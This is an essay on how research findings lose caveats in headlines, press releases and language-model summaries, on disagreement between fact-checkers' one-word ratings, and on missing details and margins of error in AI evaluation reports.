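Headlines overstate findings more often than the stories beneath them. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 176 news items on the website of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the official journal of the German Medical Association. The headline was stronger than the paper's conclusion in 45% of cases and weaker in 5%. The body text was stronger in 31%.

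Of the 176 headlines, 137 stated flatly that one thing causes another, but only 52 of those reported on randomized trials. In 65 of the 137, the text below the headline was more cautious. One headline said that fresh fruit prevents cardiovascular disease and death, but the text said that people who eat a lot of fruit are also better off in other ways, so it was doubtful that the fruit alone explained the difference. When a text made a strong claim and weakened it later, the team rated the weaker wording, so some of these caveats may have been several paragraphs down. The site is written for doctors, so a medically trained audience evidently did not guarantee careful headlines.

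Readers notice some of these changes in wording. According to Bratton and colleagues, earlier work at Cardiff showed that readers consistently rank "can cause" and "causes" as stronger than "may cause" or "linked to", but don't consistently distinguish between the last two. Replacing "linked to" with "may cause" in a headline therefore does little harm, but dropping the "may" changes what people understand. In related experiments, caveats in news stories made the researchers seem less confident but didn't reduce readers' interest.

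In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred from an article even though they had read it.

Many people who share a story don't open it. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that users hadn't clicked on about 75% of the links they shared. Sharing without clicking was more common for political content, especially when it matched the user's own politics. The data covered only links that American users had shared more than 100 times, according to Penn State, the lead researcher's university. Some of those users may have read the story elsewhere, and a click doesn't show that someone read to the end. Still, a caveat in the seventh paragraph reaches far fewer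 people than the headline.

### When a language model writes the summary

People increasingly get their summaries of research from language models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a result sound broader than the original did:

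- it turns a statement about particular people or numbers into one about a whole category;
- it moves a finding from the past tense to the present;
- it turns a description into a recommendation.

One original text reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, without mentioning the dose, the period or the placebo.

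The study's best-known figure, 73%, comes from one model with one prompt. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 not to introduce any inaccuracies, 93 of its 100 summaries contained a broad conclusion, 73 more than the abstracts. When asked only for a summary, DeepSeek produced 26 more broad conclusions than the abstracts. For Claude models, the difference ranged from one fewer to 20 more across all the prompts and abstracts.

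Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds compared with a plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its number of extra broad conclusions fell from 11 to 4.

The measure is fairly strict, since a scientist might well accept a change from "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase". Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries only with the original claims and didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader statements.

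They also compared summaries by some of the models with summaries that experts write of medical papers for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, this odds ratio would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, or roughly twice as many. But the paper's abstract says the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations.

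The press release and news coverage left out more of the study's detail. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the researchers had measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate. Its title also puts the finding in the present tense, one of the three changes the study counted. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries, none of them by Llama. The headline also blamed "the newest models", although summaries by one of the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not differ significantly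 from the original texts.

All ten models are now well out of date, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no invented or distorted statements when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer papers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro made 68 omissions, more than the smaller models did. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites several studies in which people preferred models' summaries to human ones and the models' summaries contained fewer invented facts. Models could still be dropping caveats in these studies, since a summary with no false statements can leave out a detail such as the dose.

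Models also seem to be poor at judging how far a claim extends. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people and two models short conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought such unqualified statements applied more widely, and were more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings than the laypeople. The study tested how models rate sentences, not how they summarize papers, so it isn't a replication. But it suggests that when scientists leave out a limit and expect readers to supply it, readers and models may not do so.

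### From health news to AI evaluations

Animal studies are probably the closest match to AI evaluations. Mice and benchmarks are both substitutes for something people care about more, and the qualifiers that identify them, such as "in mice" or "on high-school competition problems", are short and easy to drop. Language models could drop them too. A summary that turns "GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 on GPQA Diamond" into "GLM-5.2 is excellent at science" makes two of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, although they didn't test summaries of AI evaluations.

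The link between press releases and news probably holds for AI coverage too. Technology reporters also work to deadlines, and they often first learn about a new model from the company's announcement. OpenAI's summary of results for GPT-6 Astra gave only the higher of the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, so reporters had to go to ARC Prize's own page to find the lower one, which the health studies suggest few would do.

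It is less clear that AI companies can add caveats without a downside. The Cardiff researchers measured whether a press release made the news, which matters a great deal to a university. A new flagship model will make the news however cautiously the company describes it. But the company also needs to win customers and investors, many of whom read the announcement directly, so a caveat could reduce sales even if it didn't reduce coverage. None of these studies measured that effect.

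AI evaluations also differ from health studies in who does the work. Universities compete for prestige and funding, but a health study has usually passed peer review at a journal with its own reputation to protect, and anyone can check the press release against the published article. An AI developer often runs the tests, writes the system card, publicizes the results and sells the model. Independent testers such as CAISI and ARC Prize provide an outside check, but only on the models and abilities they choose to test.

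This makes exaggeration harder to detect by comparing texts. The Cardiff coders looked for wording that went beyond the paper. If a company runs 30 benchmarks, publishes only the ten on which its model did best and describes them accurately, its announcement will match its system card, and coders using the same method will find nothing wrong.

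## What does research on fact-checking show about one-word ratings?

Fact-checkers investigate claims, mostly by politicians, and write articles about the evidence. Many also rate the claim on a truth scale, with labels such as "mostly false." Like an AI risk level, this short label stands in for a long document. Two outlets sometimes rate the same claim, so researchers can compare the labels and, when they differ, read both articles to find out why.

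### How a truth scale works

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, has six ratings. Its founder, Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defined them roughly as follows:

- True: accurate, with nothing important left out;
- Mostly True: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information;
- Half True: partly accurate, but missing important details or taking things out of context;
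- Mostly False: has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression;
- False: inaccurate;
- Pants on Fire: inaccurate and also ridiculous.

The steps don't all measure the same thing. False and Pants on Fire claims are equally inaccurate and differ only in how absurd they are. The line between Half True and Mostly False depends on a judgment about whether the missing facts are critical or merely important. A statement that makes two assertions, one right and one wrong, still gets a single rating.

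At PolitiFact, the reporter and an editor agree on a rating, and then three editors vote, and two votes decide it. They discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, whether the speaker offered evidence and how PolitiFact rated similar statements before, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*. Even experienced staff can disagree at first. One reporter recalled a claim by Donald Trump about polling numbers that the Washington team was inclined to rate Mostly False. An editor in Florida argued that the number was wrong but not misleading, and PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True, two steps higher. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell that the staff disagreed about it.

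The name of a rating also affects how people read it. Until 2011, PolitiFact's fourth rating was "Barely True". Readers complained that this put too much emphasis on "true", so PolitiFact renamed it "Mostly False" and kept the definition, as Adair (2011) explained in *A change in the meter*. It also put the new label on old articles, including 267 on the national site, with a note giving the original rating. The local news site Voice of San Diego, which had a similar scale, considered the same change but kept "Barely True". After that, the two sites could reach the same conclusion about a claim, and one would rate it "barely true" and the other "mostly false".

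### Why fact-checkers use ratings, or refuse to

The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, 2026 (Ryan, *2026 census*, 2026). In an earlier count of 188 outlets, 70% used rating scales, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*, which is based on interviews with fact-checkers and scholars.

One reason to use ratings is that they attract readers. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Washington Post's Fact Checker column until 2025, gave false claims between one and four "Pinocchios". He called them "a marketing gimmick" and said that a news business needs bottom lines. Ratings may also improve the reporting behind them. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that now runs PolitiFact, argued that reporters have to build the strongest case they can for a rating because it can provoke an angry reaction.

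Adair described the design as layered, since a hurried reader can glance at the rating and a curious one can read the analysis. The layered design helps only people who open the article, and Facebook users often don't open even the stories they share.

Daniel Dale, who checks facts for CNN, prefers to write a custom summary of each finding. He thinks that few complicated claims fit neatly into a fixed set of labels, and that comic labels turn political dishonesty into a game. Snopes uses labels, but warns on its *Fact Check Ratings* page that a one-word assessment can be "challenging, misleading even". It tells readers that each rating applies only to the exact wording of the claim printed above it.

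Ratings are also easy to count. Lucas Graves, a scholar of fact-checking, said that tallies help reporters and readers follow a politician's record. Jim Drinkard, a former editor at the Associated Press, objected that a sitting president will always have the most false ratings, because presidents speak the most in public and fact-checkers watch them most closely. A tally gives the number of false statements without the total number of statements the politician made. Even a rate wouldn't entirely solve the problem, since fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful.

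### Do ratings help to correct false beliefs?

The evidence on one-word ratings is mixed. Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 results on political misinformation, with 20,963 participants. On average, beliefs were 0.29 standard deviations more accurate among people who saw a fact-check than in the comparison groups (d = 0.29). If beliefs follow a bell curve, a typical person who had seen a fact-check was more accurate than about 61% of those who hadn't. The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a truth scale, refuted only part of a claim, or dealt with statements from an election campaign.

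In an online experiment, Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues (2017, *Correcting political and consumer misperceptions*) had people read a misleading claim and then a correction that explained why it was wrong. Some of the corrections also had a visual rating scale. The scale made the correction more effective when the claim came from a non-political advertisement, but made no difference for political claims. It also didn't make partisan readers more likely to reject the correction or turn against the outlet that published it, which some journalists had feared a blunt rating would do.

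The two findings are compatible because Walter and colleagues covered only political misinformation, while Amazeen and colleagues found the benefit only outside politics. In its summary of the experiment, the Institute for Public Relations suggests that people rely on quick cues when they judge a consumer product but read more carefully when a claim touches on their political identity. If so, a visual summary would be less useful to them for political claims.

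That leaves a smaller disagreement over whether scales have no effect on political corrections or slightly weaken them. The experiment better isolates the scale's effect, because its corrections differed only in whether they had one. A meta-analysis compares different studies, and those with scales may also have used harder topics or more partisan claims. But the experiment tested very few claims, so it could easily have missed a small harmful effect.

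Both studies measured whether people came to the right belief about a claim, not whether they understood the reasons for it. The experiment compared an explanation plus a rating with an explanation alone. A news story that mentions only an AI model's risk level gives readers a rating without an explanation, and these results don't show how well that works.

### How neighbouring ratings became opposites

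In May 2017 Chloe Lim, a PhD student at Stanford University, released a working paper comparing PolitiFact with the Post's Fact Checker. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reprinted, the outlets rarely checked the same statement and showed "little agreement" when they did. Lim measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

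where pₒ is the share of claims on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Lim's figure was 0.52, so the outlets got about halfway from chance to perfection.

News coverage focused instead on Lim's report that 14 of 70 shared statements received "two completely opposite ratings". One story was headlined "Great, Even Fact-Checkers Can't Agree On What Is True", and another "Study Shows Fact-Checkers Are Bad at Their Jobs".

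Poynter reexamined the tables in the working paper, which listed 71 claims that both outlets had rated. Lim had placed the ratings on a five-point scale and then merged the five points into two.

| Point on the scale | PolitiFact | Fact Checker | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Geppetto Checkmark | 1 |
| 2 | Mostly True | One Pinocchio | 1 |
| 3 | Half True | Two Pinocchios | 1 |
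| 4 | Mostly False | Three Pinocchios | 0 |
| 5 | False or Pants on Fire | Four Pinocchios | 0 |

Collapsing the five-point scale into two categories put the dividing line between points 3 and 4. If PolitiFact rated a claim Half True and the Fact Checker gave it Three Pinocchios, the ratings were one step apart on the original scale but counted as opposites after the collapse. True and Two Pinocchios, which are two steps apart, counted as the same. No claim in the study received ratings of 1 and 5, or of 1 and 4.

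Poynter counted 15 "opposite" pairs in the tables, one more than Lim had reported. Seven of them were one step apart. Four paired PolitiFact's Mostly False with the Fact Checker's Two Pinocchios, and three paired Half True with Three Pinocchios. The other eight, 11% of the shared claims, must have been two or three steps apart, which is a substantial gap. Poynter was right that "completely opposite" was misleading, but its article, whose author used to run a fact-checking site with ratings, played down these wider gaps.

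Even the five-point scale assumes that each rating from one outlet has a single equivalent at the other. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, said that One Pinocchio could correspond to either Mostly True or Half True. Michelle Amazeen, who led the experiment on truth scales, had found the same problem in earlier work on campaign advertisements, so she grouped every degree of inaccuracy into one category. She found much more agreement between fact-checkers than Lim did. The two researchers studied different kinds of statement, which may explain part of the difference. But merging all the inaccurate ratings also removes any disagreement about how inaccurate a claim is, while splitting the scale in the middle exaggerates some of that disagreement.

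The published version, Lim (2018), *Checking how fact-checkers check*, was more measured. According to its abstract, the outlets did "fairly well" on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but agreed much less often around Half True and Mostly False. The number of shared claims had risen to 77. The ratings matched exactly on 49 and were one step apart on most of the other 28, with six further apart. These counts come from Palumbo's article *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*, on the website of the conservative commentator Dan Bongino.

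Palumbo also quotes a case from Lim's paper in which Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, claimed that his state had led the nation in job creation. The Fact Checker and PolitiFact both objected that he had used raw job totals, left out 1999 and ignored how many of the new jobs were badly paid. The Fact Checker gave him Four Pinocchios, its worst ordinary rating, while PolitiFact rated the claim Half True. The outlets disagreed about how much the same three faults mattered, but someone who compared only the ratings would think they disagreed about the facts.

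### Why ratings of the same claim differ

Five years later, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) published a much larger comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software that compared the wording of the claims found 749 at Snopes with a match at PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating in 521 of these cases and different ratings in 228. The team then read all 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

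| Why the ratings differed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes had more specific ratings | 98 | Snopes can rate an item "Miscaptioned" or "Satire" |
| The outlets focused on different things | 59 | Whether Congress gave itself a 21% pay raise |
| The claims were similar but not identical | 57 | How many people died in the US Capitol riot |
| Only one outlet could settle the claim yet | 13 | Whether the rapper DMX had a vaccine before his heart attack |
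| The outlets contradicted each other | 1 | What Ben Carson said about voter fraud |

Snopes rated as True the claim that five people died in the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact rated as False the claim that only one did. The two findings support each other even though the labels are opposites.

On April 9, 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. On April 12, PolitiFact rated it False, citing the Snopes article and noting that the claim had been unproven at the time. The ratings differed because of their dates, and neither outlet had made a mistake. PolitiFact judges a statement by the information available when the speaker made it, and normally doesn't change old ratings when new facts emerge. It made an exception in 2016 for a claim by Hillary Clinton about classified e-mails, according to iMediaEthics' *Why PolitiFact Changed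 its Hillary Clinton Classified E-mails Fact Check*. PolitiFact reasoned that Clinton had known the facts all along, even though its own reporters hadn't.

The one real contradiction arose because Snopes and PolitiFact interpreted the word "anyone" differently. Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation. Both sites rated the claim that he wanted to strip illegal immigrants of citizenship for voting. Snopes thought he meant immigrants and rated it Mostly True. PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

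Lee and colleagues found only one contradiction among the 749 matched claims, but they defined agreement generously. They didn't count 59 cases in which the outlets differed in focus. In one of these, Snopes rated the claim about the pay raise False because congressional salaries hadn't changed since 2009. PolitiFact agreed about the salaries but chose Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had risen, so the outlets disagreed about whether the budgets made the claim partly true. Counting all 59 would bring the total to 60, or 8% of the matched claims.

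The matching software also made mistakes, and a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong when the team tested it on claims that Lim had matched by hand. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be false matches. The team found 57 while reading the pairs with different ratings. The other 130 or so would be among the pairs with the same rating, which nobody checked by hand. If all 187 were removed, the outlets would still give the same rating about 70% of the time, so this problem probably doesn't change the main result.

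*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in Trump's statements as president. The Fact Checker and PolitiFact almost always agreed that a statement was false or misleading, but agreed only moderately on how bad it was. For 109 statements rated by both, the correlation between the two scales was 0.45, so one outlet's ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other's. Most differences were of one category, and six were of two. Agreement was nearly perfect for claims PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but its Half True claims received a seemingly random number of Pinocchios from The Fact Checker.

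The near-total agreement on falsity is weaker evidence because the Post's database contained only statements that it had judged false or misleading. A statement that PolitiFact rated true could count as a disagreement only if it appeared in the database. Markowitz and colleagues looked for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True and found just one there. They also compared about 100 of PolitiFact's ratings with those of Snopes, which had checked eight of the statements, and FactCheck.org, which had checked 21. Neither contradicted PolitiFact on whether a statement was true. The moderate correlation may also understate the agreement on how false a statement was, because the database left out claims with fewer than two Pinocchios and a correlation tends to shrink when the data cover only part of a scale.

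Fact-checkers may agree less when they work alone. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues asked three professionals to research and rate the same 207 news articles. The three were unanimous on only 49.3% of them, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative advocacy site. Some of the disagreement may arise because rating a whole article is probably harder than rating one claim. Published fact-checks also aren't fully independent, since one outlet can read another's work before choosing its own rating, as PolitiFact did in the DMX case.

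### When AI ratings seem to disagree

The same causes can make AI evaluators appear to disagree. Suppose a model needs 70 on a test for a "high" capability rating, and two evaluators score it at 69 and 71. Their results are almost identical, but only one reports that the model has high capability. The cut-off also hides larger differences, since a model that scored 99 would get the same label as one that scored 71. Lim's two categories create and hide differences in the same way. A reader who has the scores and the cut-off can see both problems.

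Sometimes evaluators answer different questions, as Snopes and PolitiFact did about the Capitol riot. That may be why Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's programming more highly than CAISI did. Their results look contradictory if both are reduced to a verdict on "coding", but CAISI used its own test, and the model may be better at the tasks in one test than in another.

The publication date matters more for an AI rating than for most fact-checks. A claim about a past event usually has a fixed answer, even if the evidence takes a few days to arrive. But which open-weight model is the most capable can change within weeks, so two articles that name different models may both have been right when they were published.

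Matching labels can also mislead. Two companies might both call a model's cyber risk "high" when one means that the model can help a beginner and the other means that it can attack a well-defended network on its own. Judged by the labels alone, the companies would appear to agree, just as fact-checkers do when every degree of inaccuracy is merged into one category.

Some disagreements will remain after all these checks, and the Jeb Bush case suggests that they may come from different standards. Two evaluators could agree that a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations and still disagree about whether that is acceptable. More testing wouldn't resolve this, because they already agree on the number. A reader who sees the 2% along with the two ratings can at least decide which evaluator's standard to accept.

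## Which details are missing most often from AI evaluation reports?

Across several audits of AI evaluation reports, the settings needed to rerun a test are missing most often, followed by the margin of error, the date and a statement of whether the evaluator repeated the test. But the audits counted different things, and some of their most striking figures partly reflect how the auditors collected the data.

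### The public record of results

The largest audit is in *Evaluation Cards*, the proposal for more uniform reporting. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 101,900 results from 30 organizations. The results came from a public database that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*. Contributors convert log files from testing software, copy scores from leaderboards and papers, or submit their own results. If they can't find a setting, they leave the field blank.

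The Evaluation Cards software splits these records into combinations of one model, one benchmark and one metric (a rule for calculating the score, such as accuracy). It then checks each combination for a few fields needed to rerun the test, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum length of an answer. Rerunning a test of an agent also requires details of the surrounding software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

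Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these fields. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. No agent test had a recorded plan or recorded limits. The check is lenient, since a result can pass even if the prompt isn't reported.

But a blank field in the database doesn't prove that the evaluator kept the setting secret. The setting may be in an appendix that nobody copied into the database. This matters most when comparing developers with outside evaluators. The database had results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the outsiders' records had 16.6%. Outside evaluators may be more likely to use software that logs its settings automatically, while developers publish in PDFs and blog posts. Some developers do publish such details, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.2.

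The share of missing details also depends on how the data is weighted. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the rows in the database didn't identify the service that ran the model, but the average fell to 73% when they gave each of the 31 reporting formats equal weight. A few very large sources that record almost no settings probably account for much of the difference. With equal weighting, temperature was missing from 77%.

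The audit's documentation figure is even easier to misread. The team scored each benchmark on 28 fields, such as its goal, intended users and known limitations, and the median score was 10.7%, or three fields. Most of these fields come from "benchmark cards", which a language model fills in from papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. The low median is therefore probably due to the two-thirds of benchmarks without a card, whose makers may have documented much more than three fields.

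### One source per score

For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, and it usually wasn't the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Second sources are much more common for famous models on well-known tests. On MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge and reasoning, 166 of 401 models had results from at least two organizations.

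Scores from different organizations often differ. The audit found 181 groups in which several organizations had scored the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a percentage scale. For example, three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

The 181 groups cover at most a fifth of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter, and those pairs are a small and unusual sample, so the result doesn't mean that half of all published scores would fail a check. The audit also gives a much lower divergence rate, 7.2%, for the full set of roughly 900 pairs, apparently because that figure includes pairs that had no scores to compare.

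The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 41 questions, like the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4, a difference of three questions would exceed it.

Some of the disagreements may not be real. The software has to match different names for the same model or benchmark, and in a hand-checked sample it matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. It can create a false disagreement by treating two benchmarks as one, or hide an overlap by treating one benchmark as two. In one of the audit's examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organization and 61.8% according to another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models.

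### What research papers leave out

Human readers can find details in an appendix that a database misses. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The papers appeared at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, most of them in the last few years of that period.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest gave readers no direct way to tell whether a lead was real or due to chance. A reader who knows the score and the number of questions can often work out a rough margin of error, but can't recover a missing date that way.

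Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measures the intended ability, which is called construct validity. This generous count includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier tests did. About a third compared the models with people, and about a third compared the benchmark with similar ones. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness".

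The reviewers often disagreed. For 46 papers, a second person answered the same questions, and average agreement was 0.52 on a version of kappa, about the same as Lim found between PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The percentages could easily be off by several points.

There is only weak evidence that newer papers do better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, examined 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language model as a judge to compare AI systems. Of these, 45.8% reported some measure of uncertainty, nearly three times Bean's share, but researchers claiming that one system beats another have more reason to test the difference than researchers introducing a benchmark. Anand also used a language model to code the papers, and gives a range of 46–67% for uncertainty, apparently because the coders disagreed. Only 19.8% of the papers said whether the evaluators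 had repeated the test, and even that may be too high because it includes papers that ran the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers.

Medical researchers have run similar checks on studies in their field. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* covers 246 studies in radiology. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* covers 137 studies of health advice from chatbots. Ko and colleagues (2025) audited 159 medical papers from top journals, and *Frontier Lag* summarizes their results.

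### A rough ranking

The table ranks details by how often they were missing.

| Missing detail | Share without it | Cases counted | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that ran the model | 98% | Rows in a public database | Batzner and colleagues |
| At least one basic setting for rerunning the test | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | *Evaluation Cards* |
| Uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% | 445 papers introducing benchmarks | Bean and colleagues |
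| Date of the evaluation | 81.6% | 4,757 papers testing language models | *Frontier Lag* |
| Whether the evaluator repeated the test | 80.2% | 227 papers using an AI judge | Anand |
| Exact model version | 72.4% | 246 radiology studies | *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* |
| Exact version of the AI judge | 61.2% | 227 papers using an AI judge | Anand |
| Full prompts | 58.9% | 246 radiology studies | *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* |
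| Conclusion about the models tested, not "AI" in general | 52.5% | About 18,600 abstracts | *Frontier Lag* |
| Evidence of construct validity | 46.6% | 445 papers introducing benchmarks | Bean and colleagues |
| Number of test questions | 30.0% | 227 papers using an AI judge | Anand |
| Definition of the ability tested | 21.8% | 445 papers introducing benchmarks | Bean and colleagues |

The order is approximate because the denominators differ. A leaderboard that lists a thousand models without their settings adds at least a thousand cases to the Evaluation Cards count, while a paper that tests ten models adds one case to Bean's.

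How often a detail is missing also depends on the kind of paper. The evaluation date was missing from 81.6% of the papers in Frontier Lag, compared with 64.2% of the radiology studies, 60.6% of the studies of health advice and 49.1% of Ko's papers. If the table used Ko's figure, the date would fall from fourth place to ninth.

Auditors also set different standards for the same detail. According to Frontier Lag, 96.9% of the papers Ko's team audited gave the model version, compared with 27.6% of the radiology studies. Ko's team probably accepted a name such as "GPT-4", which covers several releases, while the radiology auditors distinguished a model's name from its exact version.

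The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking of which details are missing most often. Evaluators usually say which model they tested and how it scored, and most say how many questions they used. They are much less likely to say exactly how they ran the test, when they ran it, or how much the result might change if they ran it again.

The details that reports often omit aren't necessarily important to every reader. Temperature matters a great deal to a researcher trying to reproduce a score, but a hospital choosing a chatbot could probably manage without it. The hospital would be worse off without a clear definition of what the test measured, the detail that papers omit least often.

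### Never reported, or dropped later

When a detail is missing from a news story, the evaluator may never have published it, or someone may have left it out when summarizing the results. GPT-6 Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 score, which OpenAI left out of its summary, is easy to find because ARC Prize published it. But CAISI never reported GLM-5.2's score on the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond, so anyone who wants it would have to go back to the model's individual answers or rerun the test.

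The audits mostly measure what evaluators never reported. Bean's reviewers and the medical auditors looked at the original papers, so if they couldn't find a detail, the researchers had probably left it out. The Evaluation Cards figures may also count settings that a leaderboard omitted but the evaluator published elsewhere.

Frontier Lag comes closest to measuring how often details are dropped. It found that 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. The difference is large, although the two figures cover different sets of papers because the team had the full text of only about a quarter of them.

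None of these audits counts unpublished results, such as those from tests a company kept private. Outsiders could spot missing results if evaluators registered their plans before testing. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, but it was blank for all 635 benchmarks.

No study seems to have compared news or policy coverage of AI evaluations with the original reports to see which details survive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, come closest. They analyzed 21,773 news articles, research press releases and social media items about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. The coverage was generally positive and became more so over time. The risks it mentioned mostly concerned poor-quality information, and it rarely explained that these models generate text instead of looking up answers. Zhou and colleagues didn't check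 the coverage against the original research, so when an article had no caveat, their results don't show whether a journalist removed it or the researchers never wrote one.

The Cardiff team's method for studying health news could show which details are lost most often. Researchers would collect a sample of evaluation reports from companies, government institutes and universities, along with the announcements, news stories and policy documents that drew on them. They would record whether each report gave the margin of error, number of questions, test settings, model version, date and definition of the ability tested. For each detail a report gave, they would then mark whether each later document kept, weakened or dropped it. Two people should code each document independently, because Bean's reviewers often disagreed.

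Measuring what reports omit separately from what news stories omit would show where a fix would help most. Suppose half of all reports give the evaluation date, and a fifth of news stories about those reports repeat it. Then only a tenth of all stories give the date (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), assuming journalists don't find it elsewhere. That share would rise to a fifth if every report gave the date, but to half if journalists instead repeated every date they were given. With different starting figures, better reports could help more than better journalism.

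The researchers would also have to decide which omissions matter, because a 600-word story can't include every setting. They could show one group of readers the published story and another group the same story with one missing detail added. If both groups draw the same conclusions about the model, the journalist was probably right to leave the detail out.

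## How much can a score vary, and what happens when the margin of error is left out?

A score would be slightly different if the evaluator changed the questions or the wording of the prompt, ran the test again, or used another judge to grade the answers. Most benchmark papers give no margin of error, and those that do rarely account for all four sources of variation.

### A two-point lead on 198 questions

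If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

GPQA Diamond, the science test in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, has 198 questions. For a score of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.0213, or about 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 85.8% to 94.2%. For GLM-5.2's score of 91.4%, the same formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points, which matches the figure CAISI published.

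Now suppose a rival model scores 92%. Its lead is four questions, and both scores depend partly on chance. The standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 1.9²), or about 2.9 points, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from −3.6 to 7.6 points. Two equally good models would score at least this far apart about half the time. An evaluator would need about 1,600 questions to reduce the margin of error on the lead to two points.

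This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. In fact they took the same test, and a hard question tends to defeat both. Comparing them question by question removes the luck they share, because only the questions that exactly one model got right affect the lead. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 32 such questions. Suppose there are only 10, and the leader got 7 of them right. The standard error of the lead is then

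√( 7 + 3 − (7 − 3)² / 198 ) / 198,

or about 1.6 points, and the interval shrinks to between −1.1 and 5.1. That still includes zero, but it is little more than half as wide. A reader who has only the two percentages can't do this calculation, because it requires each model's individual answers.

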